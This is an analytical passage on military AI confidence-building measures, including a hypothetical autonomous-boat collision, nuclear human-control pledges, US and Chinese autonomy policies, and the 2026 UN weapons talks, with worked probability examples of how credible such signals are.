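Cheating is hardest to prevent when the measure is marking autonomous craft. Any craft can carry a light that means "autonomous", so the light doesn't prove that the craft is. Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, which proves that the plane is armed. Marks used in good faith could also mislead, since many systems switch between modes and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own machines. A mark that means only "nobody is aboard"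 would give a rival less information, but captains would find it easier to understand and check.

### A collision, hour by hour

Suppose that two armed autonomous patrol boats, one American and one Chinese, collide near a disputed reef in the South China Sea because the American boat's rudder jams.

| Time | Without an agreement | With notice, marking and a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | Neither navy knows of the other's patrol | Each navy tells the other where and when its boats will operate |
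| 02:00 | The American boat hits the Chinese one, and both radio links go dead | The American boat broadcasts an agreed signal for loss of control, but the Chinese boat turns away too late |
| 03:00 | Each command knows only that its boat vanished near a rival's, and suspects a ramming | Duty officers compare times and positions by telephone, and the Americans report the jammed rudder |
| 05:00 | A Chinese coastguard ship heads for the wrecks, and an American destroyer tries to get there first | Each side sends one ship to collect its own boat, and the two ships agree to stay a mile apart |
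| 08:00 | Beijing releases the last video its boat sent and calls the collision an attack, which Washington denies | Both governments announce that two uncrewed boats have collided, with no injuries |
| 14:00 | Armed ships with crews surround the wrecks, and neither side wants to leave first | Engineers start work on the boats' logs, which the navies will discuss at their next meeting |

The collision at two o'clock causes the same damage either way. Officers in Lin-Greenberg's wargames stayed calm after losing a drone, so the collision itself might not be very dangerous. The danger grows when crewed ships arrive, because by then each government has its own account of the collision to defend and sailors to protect.

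Some invented numbers show what the signal adds. Suppose that Chinese officers would normally put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 20%. A boat sends the signal in 70% of accidents, and a government that rams on purpose fakes it 10% of the time. After receiving the signal, the officers should lower their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 3%

If the signal does not come, the officers should raise their estimate to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%. An accident therefore looks worse with a signalling system than without one if the signalling equipment also fails. If dishonest governments faked the signal 70% of the time, the officers would learn nothing from it. Gubrud and Altmann propose sealed records for attacks. If navies also used these records for steering and sensor data, faking the signal could become riskier, because an altered log would no longer match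 its code.

A crisis hotline helps only if the other side answers. Shugart writes that China seems to treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and so cuts them off when they would be most useful. In December 2023 Chinese and American military leaders spoke for the first time in over a year. A hotline also could not prevent shooting if an autonomous boat was set to fire back when hit and its software counted a collision as a hit, because the boat would fire before anyone made a call. Navies that promise never to fire first would therefore also have to agree on what counts as an attack.

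### Would a hostile rival keep to the rules?

Such promises are often enough when both sides want the same thing, even if they are as easy to make as sceptics say. Horowitz and Scharre compare a declared rule to a driver's announcement that he will keep to the right. Other drivers can believe him without trusting his character, because he would crash too if he broke his word. Most accidents at sea are similar, since neither side wants them. A promise not to attack is harder to believe, because an aggressor gains if others believe it.

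*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the theory of costly signals to AI and describes four ways to make a promise more credible. A government can bind itself publicly, spend money that it cannot recover, commit to a recurring cost, or accept an upfront cost that it can recover later through its own conduct. By this standard, a statement about responsible AI is weak evidence, while an expensive testing centre or a yearly visit by foreign observers is stronger. But even these measures, like shared safety research, are better evidence about the risk of accidents than about the risk of war, because an aggressor also wants its weapons to work safely.

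Confidence-building measures can also give an aggressor cover, as the exercises in Belarus did. But rules can make deception easier to notice, because observers know what normal behaviour looks like. A state that suspends notifications or stops answering the hotline gives its rival some warning. Shugart would let states suspend the rules, to make agreement easier, but an aggressor that used this right would lose some surprise. He accepts that breaking a rule can also make matters worse, because the other side may treat it as a reason to escalate.

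A more difficult criticism is that safer encounters, like the switch from crewed aircraft to drones, may encourage governments to have more encounters, which could cancel the benefit. China objects to American surveillance near its coast, so it may also see little reason to make that surveillance safer. Shugart expects that either side might set the rules aside in a serious crisis, because uncrewed craft let a government put limited pressure on its rival without risking lives.

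Off-limits areas would directly reduce encounters, but they are hard to agree on because the most dangerous waters are the ones that several states claim. A state might fear that keeping its boats away would weaken its claim. Navies could more easily count all their encounters with uncrewed craft, including the uneventful ones, and compare the totals at their annual meetings. They could then see whether the rules were making each encounter safer and whether governments were offsetting that benefit by sending more boats.

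## What assurances have governments given, and how much do they bind?

Governments have adopted hardly any of these rules for uncrewed craft. Their promises about military AI mostly concern human control, and none is a promise not to attack. They range from a sentence agreed at a summit to a clause in an American defence act. Most are reassurance rather than assurance in the strict sense, because the government promises to keep people in charge of its weapons whatever its rival does.

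### Nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement in favour of human control over nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their exact words. The differences in wording matter because several of the pledges cover only one of the three stages of a nuclear launch. Sensors and staff inform the leader, the leader decides, and crews carry out the order. A government could use AI at any of these stages.

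| Who and when | Operative wording | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "at all times" | The decision, and perhaps more |
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | All three |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
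| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | The decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions | All three |
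| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 arose at the warning stage. If an AI warning system made the same error today and a president ordered a launch because of it, the order would not break the Biden-Xi statement, because a human would still have made the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, cites the statement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. He may be right about the consensus, but the statement is narrower and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

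Only the American act has the force of law, and it is weak because it declares a policy, uses the word "should" and sets no penalty. Congress could repeal it, but only by a public vote. The other pledges are political statements that a government can drop at any time. The American pledge has still survived a change of president, since the Trump administration's report of May 2026 repeated the substance of Biden's policy. This continuity has some value because one government can do little to bind the next.

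Russia made its statement in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statement is looser than the Western ones and would accurately describe Perimeter, the Dead Hand system, since officers can still send its launch order. Russia also promised strict oversight by its highest political and military leaders, which fits Perimeter less well because those leaders may be dead when the order is sent.

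The fact sheet lists no pledge from Israel or North Korea. North Korea has come close to promising the opposite in a 2022 law, which provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may refer to standing orders rather than to a machine, but Horowitz thinks North Korea is the country most tempted to automate.

Nobody outside these governments can check the pledges. An inspector would have to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which a government would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. Inspectors would also lack a clear standard to check against. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop", and the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers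 on how to put human control into practice.

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the political scientist Peter Singer argues that the Biden-Xi statement was easy to agree on because neither leader would ever have considered the alternative. He points out that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions. Singer goes too far when he extends his claim to every government, since Soviet officials did consider a fully automatic retaliatory system. But he is persuasive about Biden and Xi, and a rival learns very little from a promise to give up something the other side never wanted.

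Singer worries more about how much time leaders would have to decide. Gliding hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre around sensors, so a country may detect them late. He estimates that they could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A president could have only six minutes to judge an alarm and the country would still be keeping every pledge in the table.

### The declaration and the summits

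For conventional weapons, the most widely accepted text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states agree that they should have senior officials oversee the most serious uses of military AI, test their systems, train operators not to rely on them too much, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included the pledge on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version does not.

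The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that the Trump administration has not withdrawn it but seems to pay it little attention. Its content is sensible, and an army that followed it would probably have fewer accidents. But an aggressor also wants fewer accidents, so following the declaration does not show that a state has peaceful intentions.

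The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts with shrinking support from the great powers. The United States and China both backed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" that followed in Seoul in 2024, which repeated the allied wording on nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

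### What American and Chinese policy allows

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows fully autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. Many people believe that the US military requires a human in the loop for every attack, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

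Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not explain what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the revision replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will". The vagueness is partly deliberate, since a gun that shoots down missiles leaves less room for human judgement than a drone that hunts tanks. Still, a rival cannot infer from the directive what an American drone will do. The Pentagon can also waive the senior review when it sees an urgent military need, so the review may not apply in a crisis, when a rival would most want it.

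President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has made public. An annual review makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but it also means that a promise based on the directive may last only a year.

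The memorandum's "Assurance" section is directed at American troops rather than rivals. It promises the troops AI that works and that no company or adversary can disable. Elsewhere, the memorandum sets the goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which is unlikely to reassure a rival.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided in January 2026 that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company. A Chinese officer trying to predict American practice could reasonably give that dispute more weight than the directive.

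Congress may limit the Pentagon's discretion slightly. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would write the directive's review process into law. People would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how each system selects targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not its use to choose nuclear targets. The House version would leave the Pentagon more discretion. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated with the House.

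Such a law would be harder to reverse than a directive. Foreigners could read it but could not enforce it or see the records. The Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and calls for a new robotics command, which the Pentagon is already setting up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The command would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters.

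China's public position sounds stricter. In a November 2025 white paper, quoted by the Arms Control Association, the government called it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" and that humans bear the ultimate responsibility. But an earlier Chinese paper, written for the UN talks in 2022, shows that this might rule out few weapons. In it, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. These included that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could teach itself to act in ways its makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military would want to use. China could keep this promise and still field large numbers of drones that choose their own targets.

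Singer also thinks Chinese leaders want to direct military operations from Beijing, so they want machines that follow orders. If he is right, China's talk of human control may be sincere. It would describe how the party means to command its forces, which has little to do with whether it will use them against Taiwan.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel resembles the back channel that players wanted in RAND's exercise about a runaway AI. It would help after something has gone wrong, but it would not by itself set rules for how drones behave when they meet, as the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre propose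 would.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). This commitment is much broader than the Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The scope of the assurance is uncertain because Bessent gave two versions of it in one sentence. He first said that humans should be involved in any military decision made by "SI", short for "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI. He then said that it should not "be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). The first version would rule out the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun on American warships. The second would permit almost everything now in use, since a drone attack on one truck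 is hardly a major military action.

The word "involved" is just as vague. In 2024, a Ukrainian team sent a swarm of ten autonomous drones into a field near Bakhmut, where they killed at least two soldiers. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) quotes the drones' maker as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A human was involved, since a person chose the area and launched the swarm, but no human chose the soldiers as targets.

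A week after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is not binding, and without an agreed text it would be hard even to accuse either side of breaking it. It may still be useful if officials on both sides take it as permission to negotiate something more exact.

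### The UN talks

The most serious attempt to write binding rules has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols, each binding only the states that accept it. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

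Before the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

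The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise under which a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist explains that states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or voluntary guidelines. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline, but no state has accepted any limit on its weapons.

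The United States and Russia both resisted a binding mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Russia has also opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Human Rights Watch also objects to undefined terms in the American directive, but it wants governments to define them.

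Russia is right that existing law applies. A commander who sends any weapon into a village without regard for the people living there breaks that law, whether or not a computer picks the targets. But the law was written for people who decide on particular attacks, and it gives little guidance on how much a commander must know about what a swarm will do an hour after launch. A majority of the governments in Geneva took roughly this view.

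American diplomats could have made a better argument for their position. Nobody can reliably tell whether a drone attacks by itself, so a treaty might restrain only the states that obey it. Yet voluntary norms are no easier to check, and a treaty has some effect even without inspectors. Military lawyers write it into manuals, officers train by it, and a government that breaks it has to explain itself to allies that kept it.

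Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one themselves, as other coalitions did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might shape opinion and the arms market, but it would not reassure Estonia about Russia or Taiwan about China.

### Which promises would an aggressor refuse to make?

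A promise is evidence of a state's aims only if an aggressive state would be less willing to make it, and the nuclear pledges largely fail this test. In an earlier example, a rival's confidence that a state was peaceful rose from 70% to 90% when the state accepted inspection. If 99% of peaceful states and 97% of aggressive ones would promise human control over nuclear launches, the promise raises that confidence only from 70% to 70.4%. These numbers are invented, but the true shares of peaceful and aggressive states that would make the promise are probably also close together.

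A pledge can be useful even if it reveals nothing about a government's aims. Neither side wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each can believe the other's pledge even without trusting the other. This reasoning applies best to the first stage of a launch, where a false alarm could ruin both sides, but the Biden-Xi statement leaves that stage out. A promise covering it would also restrict armed forces, which want to use AI to sort their warning data.

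Giving up autonomous attacks on people would be a far greater military sacrifice. Drones that don't need a pilot's signal can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio, and the war in Ukraine has made this valuable. But the sacrifice would weaken Ukraine as much as Russia. In Kydd's theory, a reassuring promise must hurt an aggressor more than a defender, and a general ban on autonomous weapons might hurt an outnumbered defender most.

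For the same reason, a refusal to sign is weak evidence of bad intentions. Suppose 30% of peaceful states and 10% of aggressive ones would accept a ban that inspectors could enforce. A rival that initially saw a 70% chance that a state was peaceful would raise its estimate to about 88% if the state accepted, but lower it only to about 64% if the state refused. Without inspectors, even acceptance loses its value as evidence, because an aggressor can sign and cheat.

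None of the commitments so far limits how many autonomous weapons a state may own, how near a border it may keep them, or how quickly they may launch. These are the features that frighten a neighbour, and limiting them would hinder an invasion more than a defence. The new channel between Washington and Beijing does not limit them either, but it could become a credible signal with use. China has cut off military contacts in past disputes. If it kept answering during the next one, it would give up a way to pressure the United States, and Washington would learn more from that than from the agreement to set up the channel.
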